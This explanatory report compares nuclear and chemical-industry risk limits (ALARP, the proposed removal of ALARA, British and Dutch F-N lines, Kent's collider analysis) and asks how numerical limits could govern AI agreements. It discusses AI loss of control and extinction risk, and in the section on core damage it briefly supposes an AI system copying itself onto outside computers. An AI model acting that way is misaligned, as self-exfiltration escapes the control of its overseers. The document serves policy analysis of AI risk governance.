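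Britain uses a number to decide when one nuclear restriction ends. A company that has held a nuclear site licence stays responsible for the site after the reactor closes. Under ONR's policy, that responsibility lasts until the remaining radioactivity gives the most exposed person a risk of death below one in a million a year. A numerical limit suits a closed site because inspectors can measure the remaining radioactivity, which only declines.

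ONR does not use the scheme for security. It judges threats such as sabotage and theft qualitatively instead of estimating their probability, because an intelligent adversary plans and adapts. The NRC also left these threats out of its safety goals, so neither regulator offers a risk number that an AI agreement could copy for deliberate misuse.

### Gross disproportion as a calculation

Analysts can write the ALARP test as a comparison. An operator must adopt a safety measure unless

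C > F × N × V

where C is the cost of the measure, N is the number of deaths it should avert over its life, V is the value placed on averting one death, and F is the *disproportion factor*, which says how far cost may exceed benefit before the excess is gross.

The value V comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £2 million to avert one expected death. HSE used about £1 million in 2001, and £2 million is a reasonable round figure now.

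The factor F has no official value. According to ONR, the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to consider in judging whether a cost is grossly disproportionate, and ONR has no formula. It starts from evidence given to the Sizewell B inquiry, which suggested a factor of 10 for high risks, 2 for low risks to the public, and up to 3 for workers.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a toxic release that would kill 20 people. The nearest neighbour would die in half of such releases, so that person's individual risk is 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, towards the top of the tolerable band. The operator could fit an automatic shut-off valve for £500,000 that would last 25 years and prevent four out of five releases. (All the figures for the plant are invented.)

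The valve lowers the frequency of a release by 8 × 10⁻⁵ a year. At 20 deaths per release, it should avert 8 × 10⁻⁵ × 20 × 25 = 0.04 deaths over 25 years, worth £80,000. The valve costs about six times that. With a factor of 10, the operator would have to spend up to 10 times the benefit, or £800,000, so it must fit the valve.

The neighbour's risk is now 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the upper line. The operator next considers a second wall around the tank, which would halve the remaining risk for £2 million. Some years later a supplier offers a sensor that would achieve the same reduction for £15,000.

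| Measure | Deaths averted in 25 years | Value | Cost | Cost ÷ value | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut-off valve | 0.04 | £80,000 | £500,000 | 6.25 | Yes, with a factor of 10 |
| Second wall | 0.005 | £10,000 | £2 million | 200 | No |
| Sensor | 0.005 | £10,000 | £15,000 | 1.5 | Yes, even with a factor of 2 |

With a factor of 5, the operator could refuse to fit the valve. The result depends so heavily on the factor that the calculation seldom settles a case alone. Regulators first ask whether the operator follows *relevant good practice*, meaning the precautions that guidance already recognises as reasonable for the situation, and they do not accept a calculation as an excuse for doing less. Good practice takes years of experience to develop, so a new technology has little of it.

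### Why meeting the limit does not end the duty

Under a simple limit of 1 in 10,000, the plant in the example would have been acceptable from the start, because its neighbour faced half that risk. The operator could have left out the valve and the sensor. ALARP required both, and the sensor became compulsory when a change in technology made it cheap, without any change to the limit.

The burden of proof matters as much as the numbers. Under the NRC's Backfit Rule, the regulator has to justify the cost, so on the figures above it could not order a valve that costs £500,000 and brings £80,000 in benefits. A British operator would have to install the same valve unless it could prove that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

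If the condition for lifting restrictions were only a risk limit, developers would have no further duty once the estimated risk fell below it. An agreement modelled on the British system could raise the cap at the same limit but still require developers to adopt any further safeguard that was reasonably practicable. That would give some protection if the limit turned out to be too lax. What counts as reasonable is harder to decide for AI, because the benefits forgone have to be weighed too.

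The disadvantage is that two honest people can disagree about what is reasonable. British inspectors and operators settle such disagreements by discussion, and ultimately in court, but rival governments would have no court that both trusted. Finke's trade-off between accuracy and verifiability also applies, because the open-ended duty follows the danger more closely than a fixed number does but is harder to check. The people now revising the principle in both countries complain mainly that it is unclear when an operator has done enough.

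### The American proposal to drop ALARA

Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that American radiation rules set a maximum dose for workers and the public. Under the principle of ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), operators must also keep trying to lower doses.

The second requirement depends on the *linear no-threshold* (LNT) model, in which the chance of cancer rises in proportion to the radiation dose and no dose is free of risk. Every reduction in dose then has some value, so somebody has to decide when further reductions stop being worth the money. If radiation did no harm below some threshold, a limit set beneath it would be enough.

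Counting cancers cannot easily show which is right, because about 20 percent of Americans can expect to die of solid cancers anyway, and a few extra cases from very low doses are hard to detect among them. Two large studies of radiation workers have so far found a roughly linear relationship between dose and risk for some cancers, even at low doses, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026).

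In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA as part of revising its regulations. The American Institute of Physics quotes the order's claim that they "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results", such as requiring plants to protect against radiation below natural levels. Trump also told the NRC to consider "determinate" limits, which would set a boundary between safe and unsafe doses. The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors and laboratories, had removed ALARA from its rules by spring 2026.

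The NRC's own proposal, published in July, would delete ALARA from the agency's regulations and guidance but keep the dose limits of 50 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv a year for the public. But the NRC did not accept the scientific argument in the order. It found no alternative to the linear model that was ready for use in regulation. It also rejected a "go/no-go" system, in which an operator would only have to show that doses were below the limit, because no scientific consensus supports a safe threshold for cancer. One analysis it cites concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the yearly limit for workers.

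The NRC proposed replacing the open-ended duty with a "graded approach", in which specific precautions become compulsory at successively higher doses. For example, workers might need radiation training at an expected 1 mSv a year and personal dose monitoring at 5 mSv. Operators could do more but would not have to.

The NRC's reasons mostly concern how people had applied ALARA. In 2021 it turned down petitions to abolish the principle, on the ground that ALARA required reasonable efforts, not the lowest possible dose. It still considers that reading correct but says practice had departed from it. Inspectors and companies had come to expect companies to use any available way to reduce a dose, "without a reasonable stopping point". Companies spent widely different amounts to avoid the same dose, and many spent far more than the NRC's guideline figure. Fear of uneven enforcement made them even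 more cautious.

Some specialists in radiation protection agree. Emily Caffrey of the University of Alabama at Birmingham called ALARA "a fair idea" but said it forced companies into ever stricter measures because people differ about what is reasonable (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). He expects companies designing small new reactors to benefit most, because they would know in advance what they had to build.

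The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* points out that the NRC confirmed the science behind the linear model while removing the principle that follows from it. Cindy Folkers, in Beyond Nuclear International's *Reframing radiation exposure as a "benefit"* (2026), accuses the NRC of putting industry's costs first and argues that it may be breaking the Atomic Energy Act.

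The assurance that the limits are unchanged is also incomplete. Nuclear News reports that a worker could receive up to twice the yearly limit in one year if their five-year average stayed below that limit. The level for radioactive releases from a site would rise from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year, and an operator could propose a level of up to 1 mSv if it showed that reducing its releases would cost too much. The NRC estimates that the increase to 0.25 mSv would raise the added risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 0.04 to 0.09 percent. The higher figure is about 1 in 80,000 a year for someone who received the full dose every year.

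American workers also have more to lose from the change than British workers would. In 1990 the international body that recommends radiation limits lowered its figure for workers from 50 mSv a year to an average of 20, but the NRC kept 50. At 5 percent per sievert, a worker who received 50 mSv every year would run a yearly risk of 1 in 400, well inside Britain's unacceptable band. Few workers come near that dose, partly because of ALARA. Regulators can tolerate a lax limit while a duty to reduce doses further keeps them low, but if they remove that duty, the limit alone has to protect workers.

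The NRC estimates the savings at only $9.53 million a year for the whole industry, plus less than $1 million for regulators. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that these savings could disappear if workers asked for higher pay in return for slightly higher doses. The estimate does not account for the NRC's broader claim that excessive caution has discouraged people from using nuclear technology at all. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, supports a graded approach but suspects that some of the changes are "just a different type of subjectivity". She would give workers personal monitors at 1 mSv instead of 5.

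The change has not yet taken effect, and the final radiation rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reports that officials said in March they would meet the executive order's deadline of 23 November 2026. By September, the planned date for the final rule had slipped to 17 February 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

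### Britain's attempt to define "grossly disproportionate"

British reformers make a similar complaint but want to keep the duty. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), an independent group led by the economist John Fingleton, heard from many people in the industry that operators and regulators interpreted "reasonably practicable" in ways that encouraged risk aversion and discouraged anyone from challenging it. Its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, published in November 2025, made 47 recommendations. The government accepted all of them in principle and set out its plans in *Building our nuclear nation* in March 2026.

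The government's main example is the objective of 0.02 mSv a year for the public. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 mSv a year from all sources, 130 times as much. The government argues that such a low target leads regulators to impose expensive upgrades with no health benefit. It also argues that delay harms safety and the environment, because unbuilt reactors cannot replace fossil fuels.

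The comparison with everyday radiation is less decisive than it looks, because the government has said it will keep the linear model, under which even a very small dose has a very small effect. Suppose an upgrade spares 1,000 people 0.02 mSv a year each. The model predicts 0.001 fewer deaths a year, worth £2,000 at £2 million per death. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the operator would have to spend no more than £20,000 a year. If operators are spending millions on such reductions, they are spending far more than the ALARP calculation requires. This supports the reformers' view that practice has drifted, but it also suggests that regulators could correct it without weakening the legal duty.

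The government promised an expert panel to define "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "intolerable" more clearly for the nuclear industry. It told the panel not to revisit the legal dose limits, the linear model or HSE's framework. The panel was due to report by June 2026, but it is unclear whether it has published any conclusions. ONR and the environmental regulator are to take its advice into account in revised guidance, which the government expects in December 2026.

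The government also plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, and hoped to finish any changes by the end of 2026. A definition would let operators know in advance when they had done enough, and inspectors could no longer ask for a further improvement without showing that it met the test. It would also make the test less flexible. Courts and regulators have left the term open since 1949 so that they could demand more where the danger was greater or the estimate less certain. If Parliament chose a single factor of 5, the operator in the earlier example would not have to fit its valve. If it chose a scale that rose with the risk, operators and inspectors would argue instead about the estimate of a plant's risk, because that would determine its place on the scale.

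The nuclear industry is pressing for similar changes internationally. On 26 November 2026, its trade body, the World Nuclear Association, called on governments and the international radiation protection body to treat very low doses in proportion to their risk, so that money goes where it gives "genuine protection".

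## Limits on accidents that kill many people, extended to a global catastrophe

Most of the figures that nuclear regulators use limit the risk to an individual, and such limits do not become stricter when an accident could kill more people. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying in it would equal the yearly chance that it happened. The US goal for prompt death would therefore allow a 5 in 10 million chance of human extinction each year, the same chance it allows for the death of one person living near a nuclear plant.

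Regulators of chemical plants often limit societal risk as well, with rules that become stricter as the number of deaths rises. Extended to 8 billion deaths, these rules give limits far below the US goal, but the British and Dutch versions differ by a factor of about 80 billion.

### How an F-N curve works

Dutch planners refuse permission for new homes where a resident's yearly risk of death from a nearby plant would exceed 1 in a million. But one accident can reach far beyond the zone that planners keep clear, as Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues point out in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*. The Dutch government also set a criterion for societal risk, because one accident that kills hundreds can shock a nation, while many small accidents go largely unnoticed.

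An *F-N curve* is a graph of how often accidents that kill N or more people are expected to happen. To draw one, analysts list the possible accidents at a plant and, for each value of N, add up the frequencies of those that would kill at least N people. Both axes usually go up in powers of ten. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph, and the plant's curve should stay below it.

Suppose a plant could have three kinds of accident, with the invented yearly frequencies below. The last two columns give the British and Dutch limits.

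| Accident | Deaths (N) | Its frequency | Frequency of N or more deaths | British line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Explosion | 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Toxic cloud | 1,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |

Even a neighbour who would die in any of the three accidents has an individual risk of only 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year, within the Dutch limit for homes. The plant's risk is also far below the British line, but it is three times the Dutch line at 100 deaths and 100 times the Dutch line at 1,000.

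### The British and Dutch lines

The British line starts from a single point in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where people lived beside a cluster of industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. The figure is therefore based on a political decision about one place. HSE said in 2025 that it was republishing its framework online and did not intend to change the principles.

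A limit line has the general form

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

where F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents killing N or more people, C is the height of the line at one death, and α sets how steeply it falls. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document for inspectors of major chemical sites that HSE has since withdrawn, extended the Canvey figure along a line with α = 1. C is then 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01.

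In the Dutch rule, C is 0.001 and α is 2, so the limit is 10⁻³/N². The Dutch government developed it for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) and later applied it to all major hazardous sites. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the Dutch nuclear limit as 10⁻⁵/N² for 10 × N deaths, which is the same limit written differently. For industrial sites, the limit is only a reference value. According to the TU Delft textbook chapter *Safety Standards*, local authorities may accept a risk above it, but they must justify the risk they accept whether it is above or below the limit.

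The exponent α expresses how much worse a regulator considers one large accident than many small ones with the same total number of deaths. With α = 1 (a slope of −1 on the graph), an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency multiplied by deaths is then the same everywhere on the line. Engineers call such a line risk neutral. With α = 2, the larger accident has to be 100 times rarer. The Dutch line, which has α = 2, allows an average of one death in 10,000 years from accidents that kill 10 people, but only one in a million years from accidents that kill 1,000.

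It is not obvious that regulators should build in this aversion to large accidents. In its guidance for inspectors, HSE noted that research had questioned it, and preferred to compare sites by their average number of deaths per year. *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that limit lines of any slope can give inconsistent answers. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example with a limit of 1/N. One system kills 10 people once every ten years and another kills 100 people once a century, so each is exactly at its limit. If a regulator assesses the two together and adds their limits, the combined system reaches only 55 percent of what is allowed, although neither has become safer. Under such a rule, AI companies could get further below the limit by changing how they group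 their projects.

### Extending the rules to 8 billion deaths

AI has no F-N line, so any extension has to start from the limits used in older industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that frontier developers mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, where other industries would state an acceptable risk. The table assumes a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people in the world.

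| Rule | Calculation | Highest tolerated frequency per year | Average deaths per year at that frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| US goal for prompt death | The same for any number of deaths | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4,000 |
| British line, α = 1 | 0.01 / (8 × 10⁹) | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
| Dutch line, α = 2 | 0.001 / (8 × 10⁹)² | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ |

In words, the limits are 1 in 2 million, about 1 in a trillion, and 1.6 in 10²³.

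The US figure is 400,000 times the British one because the US goal applies to individual risk, regardless of how many people die together. The British and Dutch limits for a single death are 0.01 and 0.001, only a factor of ten apart. Because the two lines have different exponents, the ratio between them grows in proportion to the number of deaths, N, so at 8 billion deaths the Dutch limit is 80 billion times stricter.

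Changing the starting height makes much less difference. Both lines apply to one site at a time, and TU Delft shows that the Dutch constant of 0.001 corresponds to a national limit shared among 1,000 sites. If a single AI project were the only source of risk, the same formula would give a constant of 1 and a limit of 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰. That is a thousand times laxer than the figure in the table, but still 80 million times stricter than the British limit.

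How strict a limit line is also depends on how the risk is calculated. Dutch law prescribes a particular computer program and most of its inputs, because different analysts' results for the same site had varied so much. *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning* (van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, 2013) found that British analysts used a frequency for explosions of stationary pressurised gas tanks that was 40 to 140 times higher than the Dutch one. The paper traced much of the difference to around 1980, when Dutch analysts reduced their frequency at least tenfold without a thorough argument. The Dutch rule is therefore less strict in practice than it looks, and a treaty that used the same line with more pessimistic calculations would be stricter than the Dutch rule.

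### Kent's question about particle colliders

Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, shortly before the RHIC collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Some people feared that its collisions might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert ordinary matter into more of their own kind until they consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists gave theoretical reasons why this could not happen. Cosmic rays also cause similar collisions in nature, yet the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years and stars do not explode unusually often. The physicists used these facts to calculate upper bounds on the risk.

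One group put the chance of catastrophe during the collider's planned ten years below 1 in 50 million and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". The other group thought that even a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent (2003) objected in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that neither group had asked how small the risk needed to be.

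Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, multiplied the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ by the 6 billion people then alive to get an average of 120 deaths. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel on the subject for the European laboratory CERN, called this multiplication "absurd". Kent defends it by assuming that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one, and that a gamble is at least as bad as its average outcome. If both assumptions hold, a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. No government would have approved a collider certain to kill 120 people. Kent does not need to assume that large accidents are worse per death than small ones, so the doubts about the Dutch exponent do not affect his argument.

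The physicists had calculated an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it, and Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero. He argued that someone who relies on the bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the true risk were equal to it.

Kent derived an acceptable bound from British standards for burying radioactive waste, which required operators to keep reducing the risk to the most exposed people until it was below 10⁻⁶ a year. He assumed that a typical accident would kill about five of these people. An accident that kills 6 billion people should then be about a billion times rarer, which gives a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

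Both inputs are open to question. Operators could stop making improvements once the risk fell to 10⁻⁶, but the limit they could never exceed was 10⁻⁵. The standard also limited the risk to each individual in a group that might number several hundred, not the risk of killing five people. Still, Kent's answer is not far from the British line. HSE's guidance for inspectors assumed that societal risk became broadly acceptable at one hundredth of the limit, which puts the broadly acceptable level for 8 billion deaths at about 10⁻¹⁴.

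After Kent's criticism, the group that had described a "comfortable margin" withdrew the phrase. In its revised paper, the group did not judge what risk was acceptable and relied on the theoretical arguments, which Kent did not try to assess. Kent complained that the US government had approved the collider based partly on the original version, and that, as far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought approval again.

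Kent also answered several objections others had raised in discussion. The most serious is that his limit ignores the experiment's benefits. He conceded that benefits might make 10⁻¹⁵ too strict, since a discovery in physics could one day save many lives. But the collider's defenders would then have to argue that its benefits justified the risk, and they had instead called the risk negligible.

Another objection was that such strict limits would halt progress. Kent replied that nobody had yet identified an activity that the limits would wrongly prevent, and that more research before the collider opened could have considerably lowered the bound on its risk. This reply is weaker for AI, because there is no comparable natural experiment to learn from. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, an earlier paper by Kent, notes that even in physics, a one-in-a-million chance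 of error in the argument is far from negligible when the outcome is a global catastrophe.

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven had considered an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk. Kent put the natural risk from large asteroids at between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ a year. He rejected the test because an unavoidable danger does not entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

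However, regulators make this kind of comparison, as the NRC did when it set its goals at 0.1 percent of existing risks. Taking the same share of Kent's range for asteroids gives a limit of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ a year. This is close to the British line, although the reasoning does not rely on Canvey Island.

### Future generations, irreversibility and consent

An F-N curve counts only deaths. On the Dutch line, the limit for an event that kills all 8 billion people is just 2.5 percent lower than for one that kills 7.9 billion, although 100 million survivors could rebuild and have descendants.

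Kent tried to include the people who would never be born. If 10 billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lived for 100 years, there would be 10¹⁷ future lives. That is about 10 million times the present population, so the limit falls from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year. The British waste standards partly supported this approach, because they required at least as much protection for future people as for those alive now. But they protected only people who would exist and might be harmed. Kent admitted that it is hard to say who bears the loss if future people never exist at all.

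HSE calls for stricter precautions when harm would be irreversible or affect future generations, but found no agreed way to turn these concerns into numbers. Irreversibility also removes the chance to learn from mistakes. According to Jonkman and colleagues, the Dutch rules developed largely in response to accidents. A regulator that has set a limit too high can lower it after a disaster, but not after human extinction. HSE also recognises that society may find some consequences too extreme to accept, however unlikely. Someone who puts human extinction in that category would want a permanent ban on the AI systems that could cause it.

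Consent is easier to quantify. The Dutch model that TU Delft describes starts from an individual risk of 10⁻⁴ a year, roughly a young man's risk of dying in traffic, and multiplies it by a "policy factor". The factor is 100 for mountaineers, who choose the danger and enjoy the climb, and 0.01 for people who live near a factory that brings them no benefit. An AI catastrophe would kill people in countries with no frontier AI company and no say in what those companies do. Applying the factor of 0.01 to them gives a limit of 10⁻⁶ a year, about the same as the US goal, so allowing for consent changes the limit far less than the choice of slope does.

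### Whether such a long extension means anything

HSE restricted its criterion to major industrial installations and warned that it might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. If the criterion might not hold for those accidents, there is little reason to trust it for an event that kills 160 million times as many people as the accident it was written for.

Regulators disagree even within the range of accident sizes where they use these lines. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people varies between industries and countries from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year, and that few regulators seem to have based their choice on a systematic analysis of costs and benefits. Extending the lines to a global catastrophe would therefore mean extending a set of conventions that have no underlying theory.

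Governments also tolerate much larger risks when they are expensive to remove. Jonkman and colleagues estimated that flood risk in the low-lying area of South Holland would fit under a line with α = 2 only if C were about 100, which is 100,000 times the constant for a Dutch chemical plant. In Britain, HSE's guidance for inspectors said the agency did not force companies to reduce a risk on societal grounds alone.

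The Dutch figure of 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year is the easiest to ridicule, because it means one event in more than 4 trillion times the age of the universe. No observation could distinguish it from a risk a thousand times higher, so a rule requiring such a number would encourage developers to invent one. In *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, Zamalloa-Chion (2025) thinks that the risk of human extinction should face stricter limits than other risks, but also opposes regulation that requires "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

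These objections are strong against the Dutch figure and against treating any of the extended numbers as exact, but weaker against the claim that a limit for AI should be stricter than the one for a single person. The British line rests only on the assumption that a death counts as much in a large accident as in a small one. Anyone who rejects that assumption and keeps the US figure has to accept a limit that allows killing 8 billion people to be as likely as killing one. Ordinary engineering already uses stricter limits. Zamalloa-Chion lists an American building standard under which the yearly chance of a sudden, widespread structural failure in a hospital should be about 1 in 10 million, excluding earthquakes and other extraordinary events. This limit for a single building is five times stricter than the US goal for prompt death.

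The British figure can be challenged for a different reason. Its constant of 0.01 deaths a year reflects what ministers would tolerate from the plants at Canvey Island, and a government that expected AI to save millions of lives could reasonably tolerate more. Raising the constant to 4,000 deaths a year would bring the limit up to the US figure without changing the slope. That government would then have to show that the benefits were large enough, and that people could not get most of them from AI systems the restrictions already allow.

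## Numerical limits proposed or used for AI

Few people who want an AI agreement have said how much risk they would accept. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, gave a figure in a late 2024 TIME essay that proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty between at least the United States and China. Members would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to loss of control. Developers could still build more general AI if they showed a regulator that their model's risk of loss of control was below, "say, 0.002% per year (the safety threshold we accept for nuclear reactors)".

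### Where 0.002 percent comes from

The essay gives no source for the figure, and neither the American nor the British nuclear regulator uses it as a limit. It does match an estimate of the average core damage frequency of American reactors, which the Electric Power Research Institute's *Safety and Operational Benefits of Risk-Informed Initiatives* (2008) put at about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or 0.002 percent. The essay's figure probably comes from this estimate or from something that repeated it. If so, the essay wrongly presents the calculated performance of an average plant as the most risk that society accepts. A real limit at that level would have closed every plant with an above-average risk.

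| Nuclear or industrial figure | Yearly frequency | How 0.002 percent compares |
|---|---|---|
| NRC benchmark for core damage | 10⁻⁴ | 5 times stricter |
| Average core damage frequency of US reactors, as estimated by EPRI | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | The same |
| NRC benchmark for a large early release | 10⁻⁵ | 2 times laxer |
| NRC objective for fatal cancer near a plant | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 times laxer |
| NRC objective for prompt death near a plant | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 40 times laxer |
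| British societal risk line, extended to 8 billion deaths | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 16 million times laxer |

Whether the figure is strict therefore depends on which event it limits. It would be fairly strict as a limit on core damage, although Canada and Finland expect new reactors to have half that risk. As a limit on deaths, it would be laxer than any NRC target.

### A damaged core and a global catastrophe

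Regulators can tolerate a fairly high frequency of core damage because a damaged core usually kills nobody. At Three Mile Island, the containment kept in nearly all of the dangerous radioactivity. There is no obvious equivalent for loss of control over an AI system, and the essay's case for a treaty is that such a loss could end in human extinction.

If loss of control had a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, each person's risk of dying from it would stay within the NRC's objective for prompt death only if they had at most a 1 in 40 chance of dying when it happened (2 × 10⁻⁵ × 1/40 = 5 × 10⁻⁷). If every loss of control killed everyone, the same probability would mean an average of 160,000 deaths a year. A closer equivalent of core damage would be a recoverable incident, such as an AI system copying itself onto outside computers that somebody could still switch off.

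The limit also applies to each model separately, and the essay sets no limit on the total risk. A hundred reactors that each have a core damage frequency of 0.002 percent a year would together average about one damaged core every 500 years. A hundred AI models at the same level would give a 1 in 500 chance of losing control every year, or about 2 percent over a decade, if their risks were independent. A yearly rate also suits reactors, which run much the same way from year to year, better than AI models, whose danger may be concentrated in training or the first weeks of use.

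The Observatory probably meant the figure as an illustration, since it introduced it with "say", and the proposal would work the same way with a stricter one. The proposal also puts the burden of proof on developers, as British law does with operators. Readers were more troubled that the essay left open when AI is too close to loss of control and delegated that question to the AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test models. One reader, commenting on a copy of the essay titled *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, objected that this left the crucial details of the "solution" for later. Another, commenting on a second copy titled *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop".

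*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), the fuller version of the proposal, doesn't include the essay's figure. It recommends a threshold of training computation above which safety institutes would audit each model. Member states would pause development if an institute found the risk unacceptable. The institutes "may also" require a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence, to prove that risks are below quantified levels, but the paper doesn't specify those levels. Its only example is the NRC's figure of 1 in 10,000 for core damage, which is five times as high as the essay's figure, also for core damage.

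Scholefield and colleagues also reviewed other proposals for international agreements. Most set thresholds in computation, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. One, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, would forbid development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist, but it gives no number for when the ban could be lifted. They also quote a warning from the British safety institute that tests of models cannot yet be used to certify a system as safe. A regulator would need tests that can do this before it could accept a figure such as 0.002 percent.

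### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, suggests a more modest use for such numbers. The paper uses "risk threshold" to mean a limit on risk, which might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold refers to what the model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network unaided. The same capability can carry very different risks, since a model that only its developer's staff can use is less dangerous than an identical one that anyone can download.

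The paper argues that risk limits are better in principle because they refer to the harm itself. A regulator can hold cyberattacks and pandemics to the same standard, and a company that writes down its limit in advance will find it harder to decide later that whatever risk its model poses is acceptable. A limit also lets developers look for cheaper or more effective safeguards.

The main argument against numerical limits for AI is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on likely attackers. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Testing what a model can do is easier than estimating the risk it poses.

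Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. A *risk model* links the two by setting out the steps that lead from an ability to a harm.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator lets AI raise the annual chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people by at most 1 in 10,000. Its analysts expect 20 groups a year to attempt such an attack with a model's help. A model that can only summarise published research raises each group's chance of success by 1 in a million, which adds 1 in 50,000 a year and is within the limit. A model that can also correct mistakes in laboratory work raises each group's chance by 1 in 10,000, which adds 1 in 500 a year, or 20 times the limit. The regulator would set the capability threshold at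 the ability to correct laboratory mistakes, and a model with that ability would need safeguards that stop at least 95 percent of these attempts.

When a new model is ready, its developer only has to test the ability and the safeguards, but the threshold depends on the original estimate. If 200 groups would make the attempt instead of 20, even the weaker model exceeds the limit, and testing the model would not reveal this.

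The NRC similarly uses its benchmarks for core damage and large early releases as substitutes for its objectives on deaths. EPRI (2026) tells nuclear engineers that "risk-informed" does not mean "risk-based", so they should not rely on calculated numbers alone. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give the same advice for AI, at least until estimates improve. Under their scheme, a company that exceeded a risk limit might have to notify its regulator or run deeper tests, but not necessarily stop. A condition for lifting a restriction leaves less room for such intermediate steps.

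*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also shows that a numerical limit needs a defined scope and baseline. American regulators once had separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), each 30 in a million, and later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The parties to an AI agreement would likewise have to decide whether 0.002 percent covered loss of control alone or every kind of catastrophe. They would also have to agree on a baseline, because if each company counted only the risk its model added to the risk from its rivals' models, all of them could excuse a dangerous release by pointing to the others.

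### An attempt to calculate common thresholds

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to put this approach into practice. Each frontier company writes its own thresholds and often relies on private tests, so outsiders can't easily compare them. The paper looks for a minimum threshold, or *floor*, that would apply to every company and that others could check. For misuse, it starts from the expected harm of each type of attack:

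E[H] = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by each success. For each type of attack, analysts calculate this with and without AI, then add up the differences. They multiply the total by an *exposure factor* that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and 2 for a model that anyone can download.

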